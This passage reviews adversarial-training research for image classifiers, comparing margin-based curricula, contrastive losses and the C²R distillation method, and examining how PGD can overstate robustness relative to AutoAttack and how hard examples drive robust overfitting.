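| MAIL-TRADES | 83.96% | 50.14% | 16.98% |
| DyART | 85.55% | 54.69% | 20.79% |

DyART was 1.5 points more robust than plain AT at the usual perturbation budget, with the same clean accuracy. It was only slightly more robust than TRADES but 2.6 points more accurate on clean images. On Tiny-ImageNet it beat plain AT on both measures by about 1.6 points each. In an independent test included in the same table, MAIL-TRADES was 4 points less robust than TRADES, which casts doubt on the gains originally reported for it.

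### Which parts of boundary widening matter

Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, investigated which parts of DyART make it robust. They started from a simpler large-margin loss from 2018, which runs no attack. It estimates the distance from the clean image to the boundary by dividing the logit margin by the size of its gradient, and applies a hinge to the result. They then added parts of DyART to this loss, using VGG-16, an older and smaller network, on CIFAR-10. For each variant, the table shows the model that did best under APGD-CE, AutoAttack's improved version of PGD on the cross-entropy.

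| Loss | Clean | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on clean images | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Large-margin loss | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| With burn-in | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential cost, $\lambda = 25$ | 85.15% | 26.78% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential cost, $\lambda = 1000$ | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| With FAB distances | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
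| With FAB distances and smooth maximum | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

Brooks and colleagues conclude that burn-in and the exponential cost help, that more accurate distances do not necessarily help, and that an accurate gradient of the distance helps greatly. The AutoAttack results support only the last conclusion. Every variant except DyART had essentially no robustness under AutoAttack, so differences between the variants under APGD-CE mostly show how well each one resists a single attack. The variant with the highest APGD-CE score, 49.26%, scored 0.13% under AutoAttack.

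Even the conclusion about the gradient is tentative, because DyART combines all the parts and Brooks and colleagues did not test the accurate gradient separately. They also did not train a VGG-16 with plain AT, so it is unclear whether 33.24% is good for that network. DyART's clean accuracy was more than 10 points lower than any other variant's.

### Pairs of easily confused classes

An example has a small margin when the network scores some wrong class almost as high as the true one. On CIFAR-10, that wrong class is often the same for images of a given class. Hou, Han and Li (2023) found in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting* that an untargeted PGD attack made an ordinarily trained network classify over 40% of dog images as cats. This happens because each wrong class contributes to the gradient in proportion to its probability, as the formula given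 earlier shows.

Their loss weights these pairs of classes instead of whole images. It first normalises the network's last layer, so that each logit becomes $s\cos\theta_j$, where $\theta_j$ is the angle between the image's features and the weight vector for class $j$. It then multiplies each wrong class's logit by $\cos\theta_j + \beta$, which is larger for similar classes. Suppose a cat image has a cosine of 0.6 with dog and 0.1 with ship. With their settings of $s = 5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, and with the multipliers treated as constants, the loss pushes the dog logit down 25 times as hard as the ship logit, compared with 12 times as hard without the multipliers.

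A further penalty requires the clean and attacked versions of an image to resemble the same wrong classes to the same degree. This penalty contributed more to the gain than the pair weights. In ablation tests under 20-step PGD, the full method scored 59.56%. Removing the pair weights lowered the score to 58.74%, and removing the penalty lowered it to 56.14%.

In the main comparison, which used a ResNet-18, the method scored 58.33% under 20-step PGD, 11.6 points more than plain AT. Under AutoAttack it scored 48.09%, 1.2 points more than plain AT (46.90%) and 0.2 points more than MART. Plain AT scored lower under 100-step PGD (45.73%) than under AutoAttack. A complete AutoAttack run should rarely be weaker than PGD, so differences of about a point are not reliable here. The method reduced the share of attacked dog images classified as cats to 30.6%, but it was compared with an ordinarily trained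 network, and plain AT would also have reduced that share.

### The gap to the best published models

The most robust published models owe their scores mainly to scale. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues reached 74.97% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, close to the top score in Bunzel's summary of RobustBench, with 95.76% clean accuracy. They used ordinary TRADES with no margin weights, a large vision transformer, 50 million images from a diffusion model and 10,000 epochs.

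Generated data made the largest difference. With a smaller transformer, accuracy under 40-step PGD rose from 56.85% without generated images to 73.77% when they made up 90% of the training mix. The larger network and longer training together added 3.7 points under AutoAttack.

The best results for the margin losses are well below this, at 60.9% for SOVR with one million synthetic images and 63.89% for DyART with generated data. Model size alone doesn't explain the gap, because Wu and colleagues list 67.31% for ordinary TRADES with generated images on a WRN-28-10, the same architecture DyART used. DyART had the higher clean accuracy, 93.69% against 92.44%, and the two runs may have differed in training length and amount of data. With one million synthetic images, SOVR was still 0.8 points more robust than TRADES and 2 points more accurate on clean images, but Kanai and colleagues did not test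 it with more data.

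## Combining the curriculum with a contrastive loss

The losses described above act on logits or on distances to the decision boundary. A contrastive loss acts on the features from which the network computes its logits, and it compares images with one another instead of scoring each one separately. C²R, the dataset distillation method of Li and colleagues, combines a contrastive loss with a hard-to-easy ordering. They tested each part alone and both together, which gives evidence on whether a margin curriculum works better with a loss that separates the classes.

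### Supervised contrastive learning

A network's last layer computes the logits from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image. Contrastive learning trains the network so that the embeddings of related images point in similar directions. In its self-supervised form, which needs no labels, each image (the "anchor") has one positive, a cropped or recoloured copy of itself, and all the other images are negatives. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020) uses the labels to give each anchor many positives, drawn from the images of its own class. The loss for anchor $i$ is

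$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{e^{s_{ip}/\tau}}{\sum_{a \in A(i)} e^{s_{ia}/\tau}}.$$

Here $s_{ia}$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of images $i$ and $a$, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. $P(i)$ is the set of positives, $A(i)$ contains the positives and the negatives, and $\tau$ is the temperature. The fraction is a softmax over the other images, so it gives them shares that add up to 1. The loss is lowest when the positives split this total equally among themselves, leaving none for the negatives.

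Suppose the anchor is a photograph of a cat, the temperature is 0.2, and the batch holds four other images with invented similarities.

| Other image | Similarity | Share | Target share | Effect on similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same cat under attack | 0.8 | 62.6% | 50% | Small decrease |
| Another cat | 0.5 | 14.0% | 50% | Large increase |
| Dog | 0.6 | 23.0% | 0% | Decrease |
| Ship | −0.2 | 0.4% | 0% | Almost none |

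The loss is 1.22, and its gradient with respect to each similarity is the share minus the target share, divided by the temperature. The loss therefore pushes the dog away from the anchor 55 times as strongly as it pushes the ship. At a temperature of 0.5, the ratio would be only 5, so a low temperature concentrates the loss on the negatives closest to the anchor. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* shows analytically that the gradient is larger for hard positives and hard negatives, so the loss acts as a curriculum over pairs of images even without sorting or weighting the examples.

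In the top row of the table, the loss lowers the attacked copy's similarity to the anchor, even though the copy is a positive, because it already has more than its equal share. This lasts only until the other cat has an equal share, but the loss gives no special protection to the anchor and its attacked copy, the pair that matters most for robustness.

A high similarity between the clean and attacked embeddings limits the damage an attack can do. If the last layer computes the logit of class $k$ as $w_k \cdot e + b_k$, the gap between the logits of the true class $y$ and class $k$ can change by at most $\|w_y - w_k\|$ times the distance between the two embeddings. For embeddings of length 1, a similarity of 0.8 means a distance of 0.63. If $\|w_{\text{cat}} - w_{\text{dog}}\|$ is 3, the attack could lower the gap between cat and dog by up to 1.9, enough to reverse the clean gap of 1.5 in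 the earlier cat example. At a similarity of 0.95, it could lower the gap by at most 0.95, which is too little to reverse it. The bound applies only to the perturbation that the attack found, so, like any margin estimated with PGD, it doesn't rule out a worse perturbation that the attack missed.

### Contrast without adversarial examples

Separating the classes on clean images adds almost no robustness. In a comparison table in *ANCHOR* (Bhattacharya, Bhattacharya and Chakraborty, 2025), a network trained on CIFAR-10 with only the supervised contrastive loss has 92.01% clean accuracy, but 0.11% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 0.00% under AutoAttack.

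*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Through Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2024) combines supervised contrastive learning with a second contrastive loss that enforces an explicit margin between embeddings of different classes. The idea comes from support vector machines, which look for the boundary with the widest gap between two classes. The paper tests the method with FGSM, a one-step attack that is too weak to establish robustness. A margin between embeddings doesn't guarantee robustness either, since an attack may move an embedding by more than that margin.

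### Dataset distillation

The synthetic images that dataset distillation produces need not look like photographs. They only have to teach a network roughly what the full dataset would. With ten images per class, the synthetic version of CIFAR-10 has 100 images instead of 50,000. Formally, distillation looks for a synthetic set $X$ that solves

$$\min_X \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\ell\left(f_{\theta^*(X)}(x), y\right)\right],$$

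where $\mathcal{D}$ is the real data and $\theta^*(X)$ are the parameters of a network trained on $X$. Changing a synthetic image changes the network that someone will later train on it, and the aim is for that network to do well on real images.

In the standard formulation, this later training uses no attacks, so any robustness has to come from the images themselves. GAIRAT and MAIL, by contrast, attack real images throughout training. Much less robustness is achievable in this setting, and the main C²R experiments use a perturbation budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one.

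Several methods build robustness into the synthetic images. Xue, Li and colleagues, in *Towards Adversarially Robust Dataset Distillation by Curvature Regularization*, penalise curvature in the loss, meaning how quickly its gradient changes as the input changes. The main rival to C²R is ROME, from *ROME is Forged in Adversity*, which has one loss term for accuracy and one for robustness. As Li and colleagues describe it, the robustness term compares the average embedding of each class's clean images with the average embedding of their attacked versions:

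$$L_{\text{rob}} = \sum_{c} \left\| \text{mean}_{x \in X_c}\, e(x) - \text{mean}_{\tilde{x} \in \tilde{X}_c}\, e(\tilde{x}) \right\|^2$$

Because the term compares class averages, it can miss large changes in individual embeddings. If an attack shifts the embeddings of two cats by the same amount in opposite directions, the class average does not move and the term is zero, although both cats may now be misclassified. The term also never compares one class with another, so it does not directly push the embeddings of cats and dogs apart. Li and colleagues replace it with a contrastive loss for these two reasons.

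### How C²R works

In outline, each round of C²R has three steps:

1. Line-search PGD attacks the images, and the method sorts them into batches by their hinge scores (the estimated robust hinges), highest first.
2. It computes the contrastive loss on each batch. For each clean anchor, the positives are its own attacked version, the other images of its class and their attacked versions. The negatives are images of other classes, clean and attacked.
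3. It updates the synthetic images on the total loss

$$L = (1-\eta)\,L_{\text{perf}} + \eta\,L_{\text{CRL}},$$

where $L_{\text{perf}}$ is the cross-entropy on the clean synthetic images, $L_{\text{CRL}}$ is the contrastive loss averaged over the batch, and $\eta$ sets the balance between them.

Li and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.4 for 1 or 10 images per class and to 0.6 for 50. They argue that the contrastive loss should have less influence when there are very few images, because it can overfit to a handful of hard pairs. Accuracy changed little for values of $\eta$ near the best one.

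If a batch contains all ten synthetic cats, each cat has 19 positives: its own attacked version and two versions of each of the other nine. The target share of the attacked version is then only 5.3%. C²R therefore acts mainly by drawing the whole class together, which also makes a clean image and its attacked copy agree.

Comparing every pair of images in a batch of size $M$ takes on the order of $M^2$ comparisons. To reduce this, C²R keeps a queue of recent embeddings for each class and discards the oldest when a queue is full. For each anchor, it finds the $k$ most similar embeddings from other classes and uses only those as negatives. The search uses shortened embeddings, produced by multiplying each embedding by a fixed random matrix. The loss uses the full embeddings of the selected negatives, so it needs only about $Mk$ full-length comparisons.

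Leaving out distant negatives loses little accuracy. Without the ship, the loss in the example above would be 1.214 instead of 1.219. But the stored embeddings come from earlier versions of the network and the images, so some are out of date. The queue also helps little when the synthetic set is tiny. With ten images per class on CIFAR-10, an anchor has only 90 images of other classes, and a long queue would mostly hold old embeddings of those same images.

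### Why the two parts might help each other

Li and colleagues expect the curriculum and the contrastive loss to complement each other. The curriculum identifies the images that the attack has pushed across the decision boundary or close to it, and the contrastive loss then separates them from the most similar images of other classes. With the curriculum alone, these hard examples would be used in a robustness term that compares only class averages. Hard anchors would be scattered among easy ones if the contrastive loss were used without the curriculum.

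This is plausible because sorting changes which examples share a batch. A batch of hard examples is likely to contain cats and dogs that resemble each other, which makes them useful negatives for each other. In a random batch, more of the negatives would be ships and lorries.

The queue already supplies hard negatives for every anchor, whatever else is in the batch. This should reduce the benefit of sorting, and an experiment with sorted batches but no queue would show by how much. Sorting can also leave a batch with too few classes. If the hardest batch contained only cats, its images would provide no negatives, and the loss could only even out the similarities among the cats. A queue with separate space for each class would still supply negatives, so it may be more useful as a safeguard than as a way to save computation.

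The curriculum and the contrastive loss also measure difficulty differently. The hinge score depends on logits, whereas the contrastive loss depends on the angles between embeddings. An image can have a low logit margin because of the last layer's weights even if its embedding lies among those of its own class. The curriculum would put this image first, even though its contrastive loss would already be low.

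### The printed algorithm and the text

Li and colleagues' pseudocode describes a weaker curriculum than their text does. In the text, they define the margin estimate for synthetic images, and the method sorts the attacked examples by score and updates the model on them in that order. In the pseudocode, the method draws a batch of real images, attacks, scores and sorts them, and splits them into smaller batches. For each smaller batch, it draws synthetic images with matching labels, attacks them, and computes both loss terms on those synthetic images alone.

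A real image's score therefore affects the synthetic images only through its label. Suppose the hardest real batch consists of six cats, three birds and a ship. The algorithm draws six synthetic cats, three birds and a ship, but these need not be hard examples. A real cat with a margin of −6 could be matched with the easiest synthetic cat. For the synthetic images, the curriculum then determines only the order of the classes, and classes with many vulnerable images tend to come first.

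If the scores were shuffled among the real images of each class, the sorted sequence of labels would stay the same, so the printed algorithm would draw its synthetic batches in the same way. The method described in the text, however, would put different images first.

The pseudocode also seems to omit a step. Real images enter neither loss term, so only their labels can influence the synthetic images within the loop. Information about what a cat looks like would have to come from the starting point, such as synthetic images that began as real photographs or a network already trained on real data. The pseudocode specifies neither. Li and colleagues have released their code, and anyone who wants to build on the curriculum should check it to see which images the curriculum scores and sorts. Until that is clear, the gain they attribute to the curriculum can't count as evidence for giving priority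 to individual small-margin examples.

### The ablation at ten images per class

Li and colleagues tested the method with and without each part, using ten synthetic images per class. The scores are average robust accuracies at a budget of 2/255. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with images resized to 128 by 128 pixels.

| Parts used | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNette |
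|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 24.81% | 9.40% | 1.43% | 23.76% |
| Curriculum only | 26.73% | 11.45% | 2.73% | 25.27% |
| Contrastive loss only | 26.04% | 10.98% | 2.10% | 24.65% |
| Both | 28.41% | 12.30% | 3.74% | 26.62% |
| Sum of separate gains | 3.15 | 3.63 | 1.97 | 2.40 |
| Joint gain | 3.60 | 2.90 | 2.31 | 2.86 |

The curriculum and the contrastive loss each helped on every dataset, and the curriculum helped more. Their joint gain exceeded the sum of their separate gains by 0.34 to 0.46 points on three datasets, but fell 0.73 points short of it on CIFAR-100. The gains are therefore roughly additive, with no consistent sign that the two parts make each other more effective.

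Even the three positive results are uncertain. The extra benefit is the score with both parts, plus the score with neither, minus the two scores with one part, so it is subject to the random error in all four. If each average had a standard error of 0.2 points, the standard error of the extra benefit would be 0.4 points. Li and colleagues average five runs in their main comparison but don't report how much the runs varied.

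The "neither" row may not be a properly matched baseline. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, it equals the average of ROME's five scores in the main comparison to within 0.01 points. This may be reasonable, since C²R without either part reverts to ROME's robustness term. But if the row is ROME's published result or the output of ROME's own code, the gains may include the effects of other differences between the two implementations, such as the attack or the training schedule. The estimated interaction depends directly on this row: on CIFAR-10, a matched baseline half a point lower would increase the separate gains and eliminate the extra benefit, while one half a point higher would double the extra benefit.

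The averages also cover only five attacks: FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner, VMI-FGSM and Jitter. VMI-FGSM adds momentum to FGSM's steps and adjusts their direction using gradients at nearby points, and Jitter rescales the logits and adds noise to them. The ablation has no results for AutoAttack, which reversed many of the earlier gains from margin weighting.

### PGD and AutoAttack results

Li and colleagues report AutoAttack scores for the complete method in an appendix table, which compares methods on CIFAR-10 with ten images per class and a budget of 2/255. D⁴M uses a diffusion model to generate representative images for each class and has no robustness term.

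| Method | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Jitter | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D⁴M | 48.16% | 22.07% | 20.14% | 19.85% | 18.51% |
| ROME | 47.94% | 25.72% | 24.01% | 24.98% | 16.10% |
| C²R | 48.31% | 28.24% | 29.12% | 27.29% | 18.95% |

C²R leads the next-best method, ROME, by 5.11 points under PGD, but under AutoAttack it leads the next-best, D⁴M, by only 0.44. PGD overstates robustness most for C²R and ROME, the two methods designed for robustness. Their scores are 10.2 and 7.9 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, while D⁴M's is 1.6 points lower.

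On CIFAR-10, C²R also scores higher under PGD than under FGSM, which takes only one step, at four of the five sizes of synthetic set. A longer attack should find more errors, and PGD did find more than FGSM against both D⁴M and ROME at every size. This suggests that C²R's gradients mislead PGD, as GAIRAT's do, though the evidence is less complete. Li and colleagues list the gradient-free Square Attack among the attacks they used but report no separate score for it.

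C²R still beats ROME by 2.85 points under AutoAttack. If the "neither" row is equivalent to ROME, the two parts together do bring some real robustness at this budget. How much comes from the curriculum is unknown. The lead over D⁴M is less secure, because it depends on the budget:

| AutoAttack budget | D⁴M | ROME | C²R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 32.19% | 28.89% | 30.56% |
| 2/255 | 18.51% | 16.10% | 18.95% |
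| 3/255 | 10.23% | 5.84% | 6.38% |
| 4/255 | 5.07% | 2.03% | 2.31% |

D⁴M is better at three of the four budgets, despite having no robustness objective. The results on CIFAR-100 are more favourable to C²R, which had the highest AutoAttack score at every budget and synthetic set size, by 0.16 to 1.75 points. Li and colleagues describe AutoAttack as a fixed set of complementary attacks, but the paper they cite describes an adaptive variant, so the scores may not be strictly comparable with AutoAttack results from other studies.

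The AutoAttack results also cast doubt on the C²R paper's explanation for why accuracy under PGD fell on CIFAR-10, from 29.12% with ten images per class to 27.04% with fifty. The paper attributes the fall to more crowded regions near the decision boundary, where perturbations transfer more easily between images. But under AutoAttack at the same perturbation budget, accuracy rose from 18.95% to 22.49%, and it also rose at the other three budgets. More synthetic images therefore seem to have made the networks more robust, and PGD seems to have overstated robustness more for the networks trained on ten images per class.

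At the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, the methods have almost no robustness to compare. With ten images per class on CIFAR-10, C²R scored 1.80% under FGSM, 0.88% under PGD and 0.49% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Its score was higher only under the Jitter attack, at 7.32%. A classifier that always predicted the same class would score 10%. Under each of the first three attacks, C²R beat the next-best method by about 0.05 points, or five of the 10,000 test images.

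On ImageNette with ten images per class, C²R scored 26.1% under PGD at 2/255 and 63.8% on clean images. MTT, a distillation method without a robustness term, scored 23.6% and 66.4%. C²R was therefore 2.5 points more accurate than MTT under attack and 2.6 points less accurate on clean images.

### Contrastive adversarial training on full datasets

Studies on full datasets examine margin-based curricula and contrastive losses separately. Several add a contrastive loss to adversarial training, but they select or weight pairs of images instead of ordering examples by robust margin.

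Bui, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Achieving Efficient Robustness with Adversarial Supervised Contrastive Learning*, found that simply adding contrastive learning to adversarial training hardly improves robustness. They measured the average distance between embeddings within a class and between classes, including attacked images. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training drew images of the same class together, as intended, but also drew different classes closer to each other. Robust accuracy rose as the distance within classes fell relative to the distance between them.

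The contrastive loss is meant to restore the separation that adversarial training removes. Their method adds it to the usual cross-entropy on clean and attacked images, along with a KL penalty like the one in TRADES. They also argue that most negatives are useless. For example, a shark already looks so unlike a dog that pushing the two further apart teaches the network nothing and can make training unstable.

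In one of their selection rules, an image of another class counts as a negative only if the network predicts the anchor's true class for it. For a dog anchor, the negatives are the images of cats, horses and other classes that the network classifies as dogs. Every such image is misclassified, so its logit margin is below zero, which makes the rule a form of margin-based selection applied to the negatives in each comparison. C²R's queue has a similar purpose but selects negatives by the similarity of their embeddings.

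Bui and colleagues report results comparable to the best defences of the time while using only 42.8% of the positives and 6.3% of the negatives. Only one of their rules discards positives. It keeps a positive only if the network predicts the same class for it as for the anchor. When the anchor is correctly classified, the rule therefore removes the misclassified images of the same class, which are the hardest positives.

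ANCHOR does the reverse and gives the hardest positives more weight. Bhattacharya and colleagues multiply each positive's term in the contrastive loss by a factor that is larger when the two embeddings are less similar. A coefficient controls the strength of this effect and grows exponentially during training:

$$\beta_t = \beta_0^{\,1-t/T}\;\beta_T^{\,t/T}$$

Here $t$ is the current epoch, $T$ is the total number of epochs, and $\beta_0$ and $\beta_T$ are the coefficient's first and last values. If the coefficient went from 1 to 4, it would be 2 halfway through. Like a burn-in, the gradual increase keeps the emphasis on hard pairs weak while the embeddings are still unreliable. After this stage, the method freezes the network except for a small classifier on top, which it retrains on attacked images.

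Bhattacharya and colleagues tested ANCHOR on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and took the other scores in their table from an earlier paper. The contrastive baseline comes from *Adversarial Supervised Contrastive Learning*, a different method from the one by Bui and colleagues with the same name and abbreviation.

| Method | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AT | 84.48% | 44.05% | 40.07% |
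| TRADES | 82.20% | 51.41% | 45.41% |
| *Adversarial Supervised Contrastive Learning* | 81.67% | 53.09% | 45.7% |
| ANCHOR | 81.40% | 54.10% | 46.07% |

ANCHOR's lead over the other contrastive method under AutoAttack is about 0.4 points, less than the sampling error of a single score on 10,000 images. Its lead over TRADES is 0.7 points, but this version of TRADES is weak. Wang and colleagues got 48.10% from TRADES with a ResNet-18, which is higher than ANCHOR's score. The paper has no run with equal weights on the positives, so the effect of emphasizing hard positives can't be isolated.

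Zhang, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data*, use the contrastive loss in the attack as well as in training. The attack perturbs an image to change the network's prediction and to make the image's embedding less similar to those of images the network assigns to the same class. Their method, WSCAT, chooses positives using predictions rather than labels, so it can also learn from unlabelled images. Another network provides provisional labels for these images.

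WSCAT reached 52.23% under AutoAttack at 8/255 with a WRN-28-10 network trained on 4,000 labelled and 46,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images. The next-best method reached 44.46%. On CIFAR-100, with 10,000 labelled images, the scores were 21.87% and 17.41%. When the methods had only the labelled CIFAR-10 images, WSCAT scored 30.00% and the next-best method 29.68%, a difference within the variation between runs.

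Better provisional labels explain part of WSCAT's large gain over RST, an earlier method that also trains on provisional labels. Testing WSCAT with labels produced in RST's way separates their effect from that of the contrastive attack and loss. On CIFAR-10, RST scored 49.21, WSCAT with RST-style labels 54.88 and the full method 59.40, where the score is the harmonic mean of clean accuracy and accuracy under four attacks, including AutoAttack. The contrastive attack and loss therefore seem to account for a little over half of the gain, which is good evidence that contrast helps adversarial training when labels are scarce. Replacing WSCAT's loss with the standard supervised contrastive loss on the provisional labels lowered the score only to 57.20, so the exact choice of positives mattered less.

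None of these methods orders or weights images by robust margin, so their gains come from the contrastive loss. *Robust Alignment* (2026) provides more direct evidence about images near the decision boundary. It separates correctly classified images near the boundary from the rest and varies the perturbation strength for each group during adversarial training. Weakening the perturbations on the images near the boundary barely changed robustness and improved clean accuracy.

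If so, spending more attack computation on such images is unlikely to make a network more robust. The result agrees with MART's experiment, in which misclassified images needed an attack but not a strong one. It doesn't rule out a benefit from C²R's curriculum, because it comes from changing the strength of the attacks, not the order or weight of the images. It also leaves out misclassified images, which a ranking by hinge would put first.

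### A test outside distillation

Repeating the C²R ablation with adversarial training on the full CIFAR-10 dataset could settle whether the curriculum matters beyond distillation. The experiment would compare the same four combinations, each with the same network, attack and number of updates, and its main result would be accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The runs without the curriculum should use random batches. The others should keep the queue, because sorting 50,000 images by hinge could fill the hardest batches with images from a few classes.

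Another control should shuffle the hinge scores among the images of each class before sorting. If the shuffled curriculum did as well as the real one, the benefit would come from the order of the classes, as in the printed algorithm, and not from individual margins. If the real curriculum did better, that would be the first clear evidence that ordering examples by robust margin improves training with a contrastive loss on a full dataset. Sorting alone gives every example equal weight, so the same comparison is also worth running with moderate margin weights, whose effect should be easier to detect.

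The experiment would also need more runs than usual. With $n$ runs per combination and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs, the standard error of the extra benefit from combining the parts is $2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. If $\sigma$ is 0.3 points, as it often was in the tests by Kanai and colleagues, five runs give a standard error of 0.27, and the extra benefit would have to reach almost 0.6 points to be significant at the 5% level. Detecting an extra benefit of 0.45 points, the size the C²R ablation suggests for CIFAR-10, would take at least eight runs per combination.

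## When extra attention to hard examples does harm

In several studies of adversarial training, fitting the hardest training images made networks less robust on new ones, and reducing the influence of those images helped. These results contradict the assumption behind margin-based curricula that networks benefit from extra training on the hardest images. The studies define "hard" in different ways, so their results are stronger evidence against some curricula than others.

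### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, a network can usually fit its training images ever more closely without getting worse on test images. In adversarial training, robust overfitting usually sets in shortly after the first drop in the learning rate, and test robustness falls while training robustness keeps rising. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, named the problem and found it on all four datasets they tried. These are their results under PGD, converted from error rates to accuracies:

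| Dataset | Budget | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

TRADES also overfits, with its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 falling from 55.9% to 49.4%. Wider networks reached a higher peak but still declined afterwards, and smoother learning-rate schedules made the decline smoother but did not prevent it. The loss of 8 points on CIFAR-10 is larger than almost any gain reported for a margin curriculum, so a curriculum that makes robust overfitting slightly worse could easily cancel its benefit.

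### Memorising atypical and mislabelled images

A network can recognise most cats by features that cats share, but those features don't help it fit an image of a cat mostly hidden behind a chair, or of a dog labelled as a cat. To fit such an image, the network has to memorise details specific to it. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* that most of the hardest images in CIFAR-10 and SVHN were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

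Adversarial training probably makes memorisation more harmful. The network has to give the memorised label to every permitted perturbation of the image, so it must bend the decision boundary around a neighbourhood instead of a single point. A new image near that neighbourhood may get the wrong label.

The timing fits this explanation. Liu and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 training images into ten groups by difficulty and tracked each group's loss during plain AT. The network fitted the easy groups early. Late in training, the loss fell fastest on the hard groups while robust test error rose. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the same turning point at epoch 100, when the learning rate dropped. Robust accuracy on the hardest training images began to climb, accuracy on the easiest stayed flat, and test robustness fell quickly.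 MAIL begins to favour small margins at the first drop in the learning rate, which on this evidence is when the network is most likely to memorise.

### Theory: attacks make hard images harder

Lee and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier, an attack widens the gap between the sizes of the loss gradients of hard and easy images. If a correctly classified image lies at distance $d$ from the boundary, its loss gradient is roughly proportional to $\sigma(-d)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. An attack of strength $\varepsilon$ reduces the distance to $d-\varepsilon$. Suppose a hard image lies at distance 1 and an easy one at distance 4. Without an attack, $\sigma(-d)$ is 0.27 for the hard image and 0.02 for the easy one. An attack of strength 1 raises these values to 0.50 and 0.05, so the difference grows from 0.25 to 0.45. The theorem holds if $\varepsilon$ is smaller than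 the average of the two distances.

The hard image in this theorem is correctly classified and close to the boundary. For an image that the classifier already gets badly wrong, with a margin of −4, the same attack raises the factor only from 0.98 to 0.99. We can therefore infer little from the theorem about mislabelled images, which are usually far on the wrong side of the boundary.

Another model deals with memorisation. Normal images have one feature that is too strong for the attack to reverse. Hard images lack it and instead have a "memorisation feature", which looks equally strong in training but is weak on new images. With $m$ normal and $n$ hard training images, adversarial training gives the two features weights in the ratio $m:n$. Lee and colleagues prove that robust accuracy on both normal and hard test images falls as $n$ grows.

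This model is weak support because it assumes that hard images contain nothing robust to learn. The decline also depends on the classifier having a nonzero bias, a constant added to its output. The two classes in the model are mirror images, so there is no reason for a bias, and without one the paper's formulas give the same robust accuracy for every $n$.

Liu and colleagues compare training only on hard data with training only on easy data in a linear model, where data is hard when the centres of the two classes lie close together. Training on the hard data gives a higher robust error, and the difference grows with the attack budget. Their theorem does not cover mixing the two kinds of data, as a curriculum does.

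### Training on the hardest images alone

Liu and colleagues measured an image's difficulty by its average loss under attack over all epochs. They trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, 1,000 from each class, that were either the easiest, the hardest or chosen at random. Robust overfitting occurred with the random images but not with the easiest. With the hardest images, robust test accuracy never rose clearly above the 10% expected from guessing, even with other optimisers or 600 epochs of training.

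Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with a larger network, WRN-28-10, at several budgets. They tested robustness with adaptive auto attack (A³), which is related to AutoAttack but more efficient. Scores from the two attacks are not strictly comparable.

| Training budget | Easiest 10,000: clean | Easiest 10,000: A³ | Hardest 10,000: clean | Hardest 10,000: A³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.46% | – | 77.60% | – |
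| 2/255 | 75.66% | 62.00% | 45.47% | 22.54% |
| 4/255 | 69.65% | 51.51% | 32.17% | 9.04% |
| 8/255 | 61.63% | 39.56% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

When trained without attacks, the network learned almost as much from the hardest images as from the easiest. The hard images therefore contain plenty of useful information, but adversarial training at the usual budget can't extract it from them alone. The experiment exaggerates the danger, since no curriculum trains only on such images from the start. However, MAIL-AT comes close to doing so within a single batch when it gives nearly all the weight to the examples with the lowest margins.

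### Removing the easiest or the hardest images

Lee and colleagues ran a fairer test that kept most of the data. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how many times the network had misclassified them during training, then removed either the 10,000 easiest or the 10,000 hardest.

| Images removed | Clean | A³ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

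Removing the hardest fifth of the data raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5. Removing the same number of easy images lowered robust accuracy, so the gain doesn't come from using a smaller dataset. Removing hard images beyond about 20% of the data began to reduce robustness, and the best cut-off changed with the attack budget.

In another experiment, they gave random labels to the 5,000 hardest images. At the end of training, clean accuracy was 4.5 points lower than with the correct labels, but accuracy under A³ was almost the same (45.67% against 46.07%). Removing the 5,000 images raised accuracy under A³ to 48.81%. The network evidently learned almost nothing about robustness from the correct labels of these images.

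Pruning helps partly because it removes more images from some classes than from others. Hard CIFAR-10 images come disproportionately from a few classes, mainly animals. When Lee and colleagues removed the hardest 10% of images overall from a TRADES run, accuracy under A³ rose from 54.08% to 54.64%, but it reached only 54.22% when they removed the hardest 10% of each class.

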